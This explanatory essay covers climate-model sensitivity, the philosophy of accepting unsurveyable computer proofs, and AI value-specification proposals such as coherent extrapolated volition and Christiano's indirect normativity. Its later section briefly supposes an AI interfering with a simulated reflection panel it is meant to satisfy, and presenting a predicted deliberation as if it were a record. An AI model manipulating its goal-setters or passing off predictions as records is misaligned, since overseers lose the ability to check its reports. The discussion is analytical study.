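Other estimates are much lower. Mann and colleagues cite a study that called the jump in sea surface temperature in 2023 and 2024 a one-in-512-year event. Berkeley Earth, as Hausfather reported in January, put the odds of the warmth of 2023 to 2025 at less than one in 100 if greenhouse gases and natural variations were the only causes. These figures don't directly conflict with the one-in-eight estimate, because the first concerns a sudden jump in ocean temperature and the second leaves out the decline in pollution, which the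 models include.

*Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) poses a stronger challenge to the IPCC's approach. Earlier studies had judged models on their warming between 1981 and 2014, according to *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say* (Aris, 2026). Gyuleva's team found that natural variability had held down the observed warming in that period. This temporary effect may have made some models look too hot.

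The team also tested the models against satellite measurements of the energy imbalance. Models that did well on both tests had a transient response of 1.9°C to 2.6°C, with a best estimate of 2.25°C. The IPCC's best estimate was 1.8°C. If the new figure is right, a given path of emissions will cause about 25 percent more warming.

Boardman and colleagues used temperature data through 2024 and reached a lower estimate, 1.81°C, with a range of 1.28°C to 2.33°C. That range includes Gyuleva's best estimate, so the two results are closer than their central values suggest. The main difference in method is that Boardman's team used only temperature, while Gyuleva's also used the energy imbalance. Drew Shindell of Duke University told Aris that filtering out natural variability was a valuable step, but he was not yet convinced that trends in radiation are a good way to judge models. For example, a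 model could match those trends because it has the wrong amount of haze.

Aris's article opens by declaring that the discarded models were right, but Gyuleva says the results still need confirmation from other sources. At least one other researcher has used the energy imbalance to project more heating than the unadjusted models do. In *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization*, Douville (2026) combined the imbalance with surface temperatures and found that the rate at which the Earth gains heat is very unlikely to start falling before the early 2040s, even with low emissions. This is more than ten years later than in the unadjusted projections.

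In November, Hausfather projected that 2027 would be about 1.7°C warmer than preindustrial times and gave it a 96 percent chance of being the warmest year on record. A year that warm would be weak evidence for the hot models, because the strongest El Niño on record will have caused part of the warmth. Temperatures in the years after the El Niño fades should be more informative.

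## Is accepting an unsurveyable result knowledge or trust?

Nobody has followed every step of the proof of the four-color theorem, but most mathematicians would say they know the theorem is true. They rely on programs and on the people who tested them, much as an official relies on a climate model she can't follow. Since 1979 philosophers have disagreed about whether this is ordinary mathematical knowledge or something closer to trusting an instrument or an expert. It can be both knowledge and trust if the trust has good grounds. It is harder to say what those grounds are, especially when nobody can compare the result with anything else.

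### Tymoczko's argument

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification doesn't depend on experience, and empirical (or a posteriori) if it does. We can work out that 17 is prime just by thinking, but someone has to measure the height of a mountain. Mathematics has long been the main example of a priori knowledge, and Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-color theorem was an exception. In the reconstruction by Secco and Pereira, his argument goes roughly as follows:

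1. A proof, as people have traditionally understood it, is convincing, surveyable and formalizable.
2. The proof of the four-color theorem is convincing and formalizable but not surveyable, because nobody could check its computed part in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians fill this gap by running a computer, and they trust the run because of what experience has taught them about such machines.
4. The run is therefore an experiment, and people know the theorem only empirically.

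Tymoczko concluded that mathematics uses experiments as well as proofs, and that its theorems are not always more certain than the results of natural science. He also thought that accepting the four-color proof meant changing the concept of proof.

Tymoczko illustrated the gap with a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius named Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then begins to announce that some proofs are too long to write out and that he has verified them himself. The others can't always reconstruct these proofs but accept them anyway, and "Simon says" becomes a standard justification. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form. We have much better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians had about Simon, but that evidence is empirical.

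Paulson accepts that we have to take some enormous proofs partly on faith, but he doesn't think this makes mathematics empirical. He rejects a comparison between mathematicians who rely on software and astronomers who use telescopes to see stars too faint for the eye. Error has always been part of observation, he says, while mathematics is supposed to be different. That explains why relying on software makes mathematicians uneasy, but Tymoczko could reply that the unease is justified.

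### Is it still a proof if nobody can follow it?

The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if I can't follow it. Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently, provided the computer uses the same methods. We may worry that it contains a mistake, but that doesn't make it a new kind of proof.

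Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, defends a similar view and adds that formalizability and surveyability often conflict. Filling in every small step makes an argument more formal but can make it too long to read. If all proofs had to be surveyable, an argument could stop being a proof because someone had made it more complete. This seems a good reason to leave surveyability out of the definition of proof.

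But Teller's reply doesn't answer much of Tymoczko's argument. A correct proof in an envelope that nobody has opened gives nobody knowledge of the theorem. To know the theorem without reading the proof, we need some reason to believe that the envelope contains one. For the four-color theorem, the reason is that certain programs ran and returned a positive result, so we still have to ask what kind of reason that is.

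### Do ordinary proofs rest on experience too?

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, who also replied in 1980, accepted that the four-color theorem rests partly on empirical evidence but denied that this was new. Anyone who multiplies two long numbers on paper has to trust that she copied the digits correctly and remembered what to carry. If that counts as empirical evidence, much of traditional mathematics depends on it.

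Suppose a careful reader misjudges one step in 10,000. She has a 99 percent chance of checking a 100-step proof without a mistake, but only a 37 percent chance with a 10,000-step proof. How confident she should be depends on her error rate, which she can learn only from experience. On this view, computers merely let mathematicians attempt calculations too long for the risk of error to be ignored.

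According to Secco and Pereira, Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know a theorem with an unsurveyable computer proof only a posteriori, but he didn't think that made it less certain. A computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than the same report from a person. This seems right, because whether a justification is empirical doesn't determine how strong it is. A reading from a good thermometer, for example, is more reliable than algebra done by a tired student.

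Tyler Burge offered a way to resist the empirical conclusion. He argued that at the end of a long proof, we rely on memory for the earlier lines, but "my memory is reliable" is not a premise of the proof. Memory only keeps those lines available. Perception, he argued, can play a similar role when someone tells us a theorem. We have to hear the message, but hearing it need not be part of our justification for believing it. In his view, we are entitled to accept an intelligible message that someone presents as true unless we have reasons for doubt. In 1998 he extended this reasoning to computers.

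Users can easily lose this entitlement. When Lean's kernel accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, they gained a specific reason to doubt the kernel. To trust it again, they needed empirical evidence about which versions had the bug and whether other checkers shared it. A faulty program can also print "proved" as intelligibly as a sound one. Burge's argument therefore applies better to a user with no reason for suspicion than to an auditor.

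Womack distinguishes experiences that give us a reason to think a theorem is false from those that only undermine our confidence in it. Learning that a processor was defective, for example, should make us trust its results less, but it gives us no reason to think that some map needs five colors. Womack uses this distinction to argue that Philip Kitcher, who denied that mathematics is a priori, set requirements for a priori knowledge that are too strong. A proof can justify a theorem without using experience as a premise, even if some experiences could shake our confidence in the theorem.

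In 2007 Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord defended a priori knowledge in a more practical way. They separated finding a proof from checking it, so that only a small, fixed checker has to be trustworthy. We can understand the checker's rules, and with enough time and paper we could apply them by hand. A machine applies the same rules faster. They concluded that such a machine can justify a theorem in much the same way as a surveyable proof does.

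They also argued that we can know that a statement is true even if we can't take it in. Suppose n is a particular number with a billion digits. Nobody could read the statement "n = n" with all the digits written out, but we know it is true. Similarly, we can know that whatever statement a proof establishes follows from its premises, even if the statement is too long to understand.

This defense works much better for Gonthier's formal proof than for the 1976 proof, because Appel and Haken used programs written for that one problem. It also requires the machine to have followed the rules, which we know from experience. Arkoudas and Bringsjord could answer that someone reading a short proof also depends on a working brain. If that doesn't make her knowledge empirical, it is hard to see why depending on a working processor should. The disagreement is then about where to draw the line between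 a priori and empirical knowledge, and an auditor would have to run the same tests wherever it is drawn.

### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis proposed that mathematicians become confident in a theorem through a process in which the written proof is only one step. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, who may find a mistake or a simpler argument. If the proof survives, referees and readers examine it, and others use the theorem, generalize it and connect it to what they already know. Tymoczko and most of his critics, by contrast, wrote as if one person had to judge the proof.

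David Hume expressed a similar idea in 1739, when he wrote that a mathematician grows more confident in his proof each time he goes over it, more so when his friends approve, and most of all when the learned world applauds.

De Millo and his colleagues used their account to attack the idea of proving programs correct. They expected such proofs to be so long and dull that nobody would read them, discuss them or use them elsewhere. They argued that unless people did these things, the proofs could not make anyone confident. They accepted that people would study proofs about short, interesting algorithms. But they did not think a large system was just a collection of such algorithms, so they doubted its verification could be a collection of readable proofs.

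This account convincingly describes how mathematicians came to believe theorems in 1979, but it is weaker on when they *should* believe them. Social acceptance is good evidence only if some of the people involved look hard for mistakes. Kempe's false proof of the four-color theorem was accepted for eleven years, even though mathematicians could easily have read it.

Computers now also check some proofs before people can follow them. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed in September that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, claiming a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow. It also said that Tristan Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, long before anyone could have read its 17 million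 lines.

If the social account meant that people can't reasonably believe a theorem until others have read its proof, this case is strong evidence against it. But social activity still mattered. Experts had examined Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and used it to prove other theorems. People had written several checkers, argued about their designs and repaired their bugs. They had done for the statement and the checkers much of what De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said mathematicians do for proofs. All three also accepted that people would study some kinds of program, and a small checker is close to one of those.

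Readers still have work to do after a checker accepts a proof. Lei and Ren's simplification of OpenAI's proof about fluid flow is part of the process De Millo and his colleagues described, except that the process now starts after people are confident in the theorem.

### Is a Lean certificate an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that accepting an unsurveyable result is basically trust. He believes results that Lean has verified, but by the standard he favors, he doesn't *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

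Friedman takes this standard from René Descartes, who tried to accept nothing he could still doubt. We can't live that way in most matters, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can come close. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. We can test the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points by trying to picture a line that meets it in three. Failing to do so makes the claim convincing and improves our mental picture of lines and circles.

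Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who tries to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who accepts it only when the argument leaves no choice. Friedman says a proof assistant mechanizes the skeptic. He accepts that this is useful but finds the resulting certificate an unsatisfying substitute for human skepticism.

However, the word "authority" covers quite different cases. If a famous mathematician says that a theorem is true, we have to take her word for it. If she publishes a formal proof, people who distrust her can run a checker on it, so they depend on the checker rather than on her. Other people can also repeat the tests that Xena recommends for AI-written code.

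Friedman's standard would also rule out a great deal that mathematicians normally say they know. Paulson observes that doing mathematics already means trusting tens of thousands of pages of other people's work. A group theorist who uses the classification of finite simple groups has almost certainly not checked all of it. If she doesn't know that it is true, then neither does anyone else, and we would need another word for a belief that is better supported than a guess.

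Friedman's argument is stronger as an account of what a certificate leaves out. A proof assistant tests whether each step follows, but a human skeptic might also ask whether the definition is a good one, whether the theorem needs all its assumptions, or why an obvious shortcut fails. The prover may learn something by answering, even if the original proof was correct.

### Opacity and reliability

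Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea of epistemic opacity, also defined a stronger form: a process is *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all the steps that matter. Durán and Formanek point out that this depends on what "impossible" means, since it is logically possible for a person to live for a billion years and check every step of a climate simulation. They therefore take it to mean impossible for human beings with limited time, space and mental ability, which makes most scientific computing essentially opaque.

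Julian Newman disagrees, because he thinks opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering. Programmers can divide a well-designed program into modules that people can understand and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates some opacity. A module is useful largely because other programmers don't have to know what happens inside it. Modules make errors easier to find, but a program made of clear modules can still perform a trillion steps, far more than anyone could check by hand.

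Durán and Formanek argue that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, whether or not they can follow it. If we had to survey a process to be justified in believing its results, we would have no justification for believing most simulations. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a good cup from a bad machine is just luck.

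Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, agreement between models with different structures, the past successes and failures of simulations, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak by itself, because experts can have idiosyncratic views, while verification and validation often settle whether a simulation is reliable. But Durán and Formanek can't say how much reliability each source adds.

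Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to other algorithms, including machine learning. He groups the evidence into technical performance, scientific practice and how communities come to accept an algorithm. He compares this with a microscope, which we trust because its makers used the laws of optics, trained observers know what to look for, and other scientists can accept or reject what those observers report.

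### Accuracy is not enough

Durán doesn't think a good score is enough to justify belief. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a common measure for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again, it did no better than guessing. The original network had therefore apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

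Durán argues that this doesn't justify believing that a particular person is a criminal. Developers can raise a score by choosing the data and adjusting the settings, and no accepted science supports inferring crime from a face. Explaining how the network reached its answer would show which facial features it used, but not that they have anything to do with crime.

Another problem is that the network's results would be less reliable where criminals are rarer. Suppose it classifies 95 percent of criminals and 95 percent of non-criminals correctly. About 40 percent of the people in the photographs are criminals, so roughly 93 percent of those it flags would be criminals. In a town of 10,000 people with 100 criminals, the same network would correctly flag 95 people and wrongly flag 495, so only 16 percent of the people it flagged would be criminals.

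An algorithm's reliability can depend on how broadly we define its task, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises this as an objection to computational reliabilism. Some of the theory's supporters suggest that when a doctor and a machine disagree, we should defer to the more reliable one. Suppose a machine diagnoses 95 percent of adults correctly but only 65 percent of children, and a tenth of the patients are children. Its overall rate is 92 percent. A doctor who gets 90 percent right in both groups is less reliable than the machine overall but much more reliable for a child.

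For a child, we should clearly use the figure for children. But if we kept dividing the cases by age, symptoms and hospital, each group would eventually contain only one patient, and we couldn't measure a rate. We have to decide which differences matter, which usually requires knowing something about how the machine works. Reliabilism was meant to let us believe results without following the process. It probably lets us skip most of the steps, but we still need some understanding of the process.

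Another objection is that the evidence of reliability also needs support. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation that depends on random numbers. If the program that generates them is faulty, the results may be worthless, so we need some reason to trust that program too. Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons for trusting their methods, which is closer to how scientists behave than Goldman's theory, which doesn't require a person to show that a reliable process is reliable. But those reasons depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

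In practice, scientists usually stop asking for further justification when a method has passed many different tests and nobody has a specific reason to doubt it. This doesn't solve the philosophical problem of regress, but any theory that requires reasons for beliefs faces the same problem. The regress is more worrying when every justification in the chain depends on the same untested assumption.

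### Reliability without an external check

A reliable process gives mostly true results, so the direct way to measure reliability is to compare its results with the right answers. Suppose a program gets all 300 test cases right. A program with a 1 percent error rate would have about a 5 percent chance of doing that, so we can be fairly confident that this program's error rate is below 1 percent, at least for cases like those.

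Some programs can't be checked against known answers in the cases that matter. One example is a program that estimates how much radioactive material will leak from an underground store over 10,000 years. Engineers can test parts of it, for instance by measuring how fast water moves through the rock. They can also study similar cases, such as Oklo in Gabon, where natural nuclear reactions occurred nearly two billion years ago and geologists can still trace how far some of the waste has moved. But someone has to judge whether an engineered store is similar enough to Oklo, and the program's record can't settle that.

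Mathematics avoids this problem because its own rules define what counts as a mistake, whereas no such rules settle how the rock will behave. People can therefore prove that a checker such as con-leche is correct without waiting for observations to confirm its results.

Durán and Formanek suggest that comparing one simulation with another can also help validate both. They cite Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who compared two models of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into cells on a map. If models this different agree, the result probably doesn't depend on how they represent the population. But the two used identical starting conditions, so their agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in those conditions. Calling the comparison validation is therefore misleading unless at least one of the models has been tested against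 observations.

Durán counts scientific practice and social acceptance as evidence partly because the phenomena an algorithm describes are often inaccessible. They can help if the same practices have worked on problems whose answers could be checked. A method that geologists have tested at fifty sites deserves some trust at the next one. But if experts in a field have never been able to check their judgments, their agreement mainly shows that they think alike. Without any external check, we can still establish that a program meets its specification, and sometimes that a different method gives the same result. To conclude more than that, we need some reason to think the specification is right.

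### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

On September 11, 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook.

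Adding up the odd numbers from 1 shows the difference between knowing and understanding. The running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which are all squares. A formal proof can establish that this never fails, but we can also use tiles to see why. If we start with one tile and add three more around a corner, we get a two-by-two square. Five more make it three by three, and each larger square needs the next odd number of tiles. Someone who knows only the theorem has to work out separately that 7 + 9 + 11 is 36 − 9, but someone who understands the tiling can see it at once, because those tiles form a six-by-six square with a three-by-three corner missing.

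Working on a problem can bring understanding even if the attempt fails. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, which give 12, 18 and 24, which give 6 and 6. He found that taking differences repeatedly always reduces nth powers to a constant. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials much better when he studied them later.

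Gowers still declined to sign the declaration. He thinks some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, while others see it the other way around, and he doesn't want to call either attitude wrong. Hales instead values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization. A formal proof that nobody understands may be entirely satisfactory for that purpose.

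M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, agrees with the declaration about understanding but thinks it is too easy on mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing results, so it is strange to blame machines for doing so efficiently. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have done for proofs of open problems. This would help only if they could agree on which explanations are good, which is harder than agreeing on whether a proof is valid.

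Sometimes it is enough to know that a theorem is true. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. If it were proved, those theorems would no longer depend on an unproved assumption, and mathematicians could rely on them without reading the proof. In other cases, knowing that a theorem is true adds less. An earlier post from March on Computational Complexity (2026) asks whether readers would be satisfied by a Lean-verified proof of P ≠ NP that they couldn't understand. P ≠ NP says, roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists already believe this, so they would mainly want to know why it is true and what else the argument could prove.

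Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, whose reply appeared with Doğan's, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that GPS lets people find their location without any expertise. This is a good argument for using reliable tools, but GPS users soon find out if they have been sent to the wrong street, and proof checkers reject invalid steps in a formal proof. People who rely on a result with neither protection have more need to understand it, because they may have no other way to notice an error.

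## What would it mean to compute values?

To compute a value, someone would first have to say what the computation should find. Most proposals start from the old philosophical idea that what is good for people, or what they should aim at, is what they would endorse under better conditions, such as knowing more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who work on making AI safe, have each turned this idea into a procedure that defines a goal for an AI. Nobody could follow either procedure in full, and the AI might never carry it out.

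### Ideal advisors

Someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water wants to drink it, but drinking it would be bad for her. We might say instead that something is good for her if she would want it with full information. But if she wants to see a film, it is good for her to look up when it starts, and a version of her who knew everything would have no reason to look. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 use examples like these to explain why several philosophers, in what are called ideal-advisor theories, ask what the better-informed version would *advise*.

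In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in reasoning. This fully informed version of the person already knows when a film starts, but can still want the real person to look it up.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that one person may have many ideal advisors who disagree. Suppose Maria cares most about adventure at 25 and about family at 60, and a company offers her a job abroad. An ideal version of the younger Maria might advise her to take it, and an ideal version of the older Maria might advise her to refuse, even though both know exactly how each life would go. Picking one advisor seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing it.

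Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider a reply based on a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: we could simulate many versions of Maria, starting from different ages and developing in different ways, and let some of them vote and trade with one another in a parliament. They think this may not adequately define what is good for her, but could still help an AI find out. Someone would still have to choose the parliament's members and voting rules. Choosing members at random would be a bad idea if, for example, most of the simulated lives drove Maria insane.

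### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to everyone alive. The proposed AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would act only where the resulting wishes largely agree.

The first of these changes is the simplest. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. An AI that considered this hope would not include the killing in Fred's extrapolated wishes. The AI would also try to predict how people influence one another, so it would not model Fred as reflecting alone.

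Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong with an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If there is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your extrapolated wish has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You would reject a banana if you got one but complain if you didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would need long education and argument, and at a long distance you would find the result incomprehensible.

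Yudkowsky regarded these terms as makeshift, but they affect what the AI should do. If there is too much spread and muddle, it should stop and fail visibly instead of guessing. He also accepted that humanity may not want anything coherent. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so agreement doesn't simply mean a majority.

The result is hard to judge if it is far from people's present values. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But many people in 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage in 2000, so a judge might be horrified either because the extrapolation went wrong or because the outcome is a moral improvement the judge can't yet appreciate.

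The procedure was meant as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends it only for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can give it a complicated goal.

### A goal defined by someone's answer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tries to define such a goal mathematically. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what to value instead of a list of values. In outline, Christiano's definition has three steps:

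1. **Define a person.** Researchers collect detailed data about a volunteer's brain and use it to pick out a mathematical model of that person, roughly the simplest one that fits the data. They don't have to find the model, only to describe it precisely enough that the description refers to something.
2. **Define a setting for deliberation.** The definition places the modeled person in an imaginary environment with a computer of unlimited power and as much time as needed. The person can study, test ideas and use the computer to get help.
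3. **Use the answer as the goal.** At the end, the person writes down a mathematical expression for a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as large as possible.

A person can write a mathematical expression that describes the world, including an AI, and has a higher value if the AI acts well. The AI can then change the expression's value through its actions.

Christiano believed this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. His claim depends on the modeled person thinking well, because a person who was too confused, or who went mad during the deliberation, could write down a terrible goal.

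### Estimating an answer without running the procedure

Nobody could build the unlimited computer in Christiano's definition. The AI is supposed to reason about what the person would write, which can be much easier than carrying out the deliberation. For example, 7<sup>1000</sup> has 846 digits, but we can find the last one without calculating the others. The last digits of successive powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 4, the last digit of 7<sup>1000</sup> is 1.

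The AI could perhaps conclude in a similar way that the person would not want it to kill everyone, long before it could predict the rest of the answer. But it would usually have to settle for probabilities. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after idealized reflection. Suppose an AI is sure he would give one world 6 points, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance he would give another world 10 points and a 20 percent chance he would give it none. The second world has an expected value of 8, so the AI should prefer it, even though nobody has carried out the reflection.

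Yudkowsky's procedure would rely on estimates too. He describes detailed models of individual minds to define what the AI should approximate, but thinks rough predictions about the whole population might be enough for a few urgent decisions. One reason to avoid detailed simulations is that a simulated person might be conscious. But Yudkowsky worries that ruling out conscious simulations could bias the estimates.

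A comment on crazy88's post, apparently by Yudkowsky, compares this to chess. A computer with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. No real computer can do that, but programmers can still write programs that approximate perfect play, so a definition can be useful even if nobody can run it. A chess program that estimates badly will lose games, but there may be no similar sign that an AI has misjudged a person's idealized reflection.

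If someone runs a procedure, an auditor can in principle ask for a record of the run, such as what the simulated person read and where she changed her mind. If the AI only estimates the output, it never simulates those events, so the auditor can inspect only its reasons for the prediction. The AI might produce a convincing transcript of the deliberation, but that would be part of the prediction rather than a record.

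In a later design by Christiano, *Implementing our considered judgment*, a program refers a random 1 percent of questions to him and predicts what he would have said about the rest. Comparing its predictions with his real answers would probably reveal frequent errors. But this can test only predictions of answers he can actually give, not predictions of what he would think after a thousand years.

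### A panel that reflects for a thousand years

Suppose a government has to choose between policy A, which leaves the wild animals in its forests alone, and policy B, which treats them for painful parasites. The government asks an AI which policy a panel of twelve people would rank first after reflecting for a thousand years. The procedure models each person, gives the panel a library and a place to talk, prevents anyone from aging, and ends with a majority vote. Following the members one after another at normal speed would take 12,000 years.

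The AI reports that B comes first. An error could have entered in any of these places:

- **The specification.** Seven members might prefer B by 1 point each, while five prefer A by 3 points each. B wins the vote by 7 to 5, but A wins by 15 points to 7. If the government should have counted strength of preference, a perfect run would still give the wrong ranking.
- **The inputs.** One member may have been grieving when researchers recorded her brain, or the library may be wrong about which animals feel pain.
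- **The model.** The simulated members may respond to arguments differently from the real ones. If a small error in someone's simulated opinion grew by 1 percent a year, it would be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years. If it shrank by 1 percent a year, it would almost disappear.
- **The code.** The program might swap the labels of the two policies. The output would look just as plausible.
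- **The hardware.** A defective processor might change a vote, or change one remark early in the discussion that affects everything after it.
- **The interpretation.** The AI might say there is an 80 percent chance that the panel would rank B first. An official could misreport this as 80 percent of the panel supporting B, or as 80 percent of citizens supporting it today.

If the AI only estimates the result, its prediction can be wrong even if the specification, inputs and model are all fine. Bugs and faulty chips can then affect the AI's reasoning about the panel, rather than a simulation of the panel.

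The AI may also have a reason to interfere. If its goal is to satisfy the panel, it would benefit from a panel that was easy to satisfy. The specification therefore shouldn't let the imagined members take advice from the AI, at least until they know how to do so safely.

### Two meanings of "correct"

Even if none of these errors occurred, people could disagree about whether the ranking was correct. The winner of a fair lottery is whoever the draw picks, so we only have to check that the organizers ran the draw properly. In a criminal trial, though, the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and a jury can follow all the rules and still convict an innocent person. John Rawls drew a similar distinction between fair gambling and criminal trials.

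On one view, the panel's ranking is like the lottery, in that policy B is better *because* the panel would rank it first after a thousand years. The AI's answer is then correct if it matches what faithfully running the procedure would produce, whether the AI runs the procedure or only estimates the result. This makes the question precise, but the answer depends heavily on how the procedure is specified. Changing the voting rule could make A the better policy, even if nothing about the animals or the people changed.

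On another view, the panel is like the jury. Whether the government should treat wild animals for parasites is a moral question whose answer doesn't depend on what the panel concludes. In that case, we need both faithful execution and some reason to think that this kind of reflection leads people toward the truth, because all twelve members might start with the same prejudice against wild animals and spend a thousand years finding better arguments for it.

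The standard can be independent of the panel and still depend on the citizens' minds. For example, someone who accepts Railton's theory could use the panel to estimate what fully informed versions of the citizens would advise, and the panel could get this wrong. Muehlhauser and crazy88 interpret Yudkowsky's proposal in roughly this way, as a means of finding out what people value and not as a definition of it. Yudkowsky writes that the procedure would have no moral authority, and that he would have no obligation to change his mind if it disagreed with him.

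### Choices that no fact settles

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that the lottery view has a deeper problem. If something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of her would value it, we need to know which idealization counts. We can't choose the one most likely to find the right answer, because on this view there is no right answer until we have chosen.

Full information may not be a neutral standard for deciding what someone values. No human brain could hold it, and Carlsmith imagines that a fully informed version of himself might need a brain the size of a galaxy and want a world that the real Carlsmith couldn't understand. The order in which someone learned the facts might also affect what she ended up valuing. And if she values both honesty and kindness for their own sake, she may know every fact and still not know which matters more when they conflict.

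Her present views about how to reflect could settle some of these choices, but those views may conflict or seem mistaken. She might, for example, want to lock in her beliefs before she learns anything that could change them. We could instead ask which procedure her idealized self would choose, but that is circular, and bad procedures can easily pass the test. For example, a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

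To adapt one of Carlsmith's examples, suppose a novel in the panel's library turns most altruists into egoists without any false statements or faulty arguments. Members who read it would say it had helped them see more clearly, while members who hadn't might call it manipulation. The specification has to include the novel or leave it out. One choice may be more likely to lead the panel to an independent moral truth, if there is one, but if the procedure defines what is right, there may be no fact about which choice is better.

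Carlsmith concludes that people sometimes have to create their values by choosing, rather than discover them by asking what an ideal self would think. He doesn't infer that any choice is as good as any other, because different idealized versions of a person may agree on a lot. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks.

How much this matters for the forests depends on how much the panel's ranking varies with the specification. Suppose researchers write a hundred versions that all seem reasonable, with different members, voting rules and libraries. If 97 of them would rank B first, the choice of version hardly matters, at least for someone who thinks the researchers considered the right range. If only 52 would, the policy depends largely on who chooses the version.

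## Which sources of trust carry over to computed values?

An official learns from the AI that the panel would treat the forest animals for parasites, and she has to decide how much to rely on this. Mathematicians and climate scientists have used at least eight kinds of check on computations they couldn't follow. Each check worked because some condition held, and that condition may not hold for the panel. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between these checks and computed values, so the verdicts here are inferences from the mathematical and scientific cases, except where a named author argues for one.

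### Checking the run

Repeating a computation can expose a fault because a program with fixed inputs has only one right output. If researchers record all of the panel's inputs, including any random numbers, a second computer should reproduce the whole thousand years exactly. Repetition therefore carries over, though it would be expensive.

Writing the program again from scratch is harder. Gašper Fijavž could do this for the four-color theorem because his programs had to give a definite answer for each of the same 633 configurations. Two teams modeling the same twelve people would make many small choices differently. These differences can grow over a thousand years, so the two panels might disagree even if neither team made a mistake.

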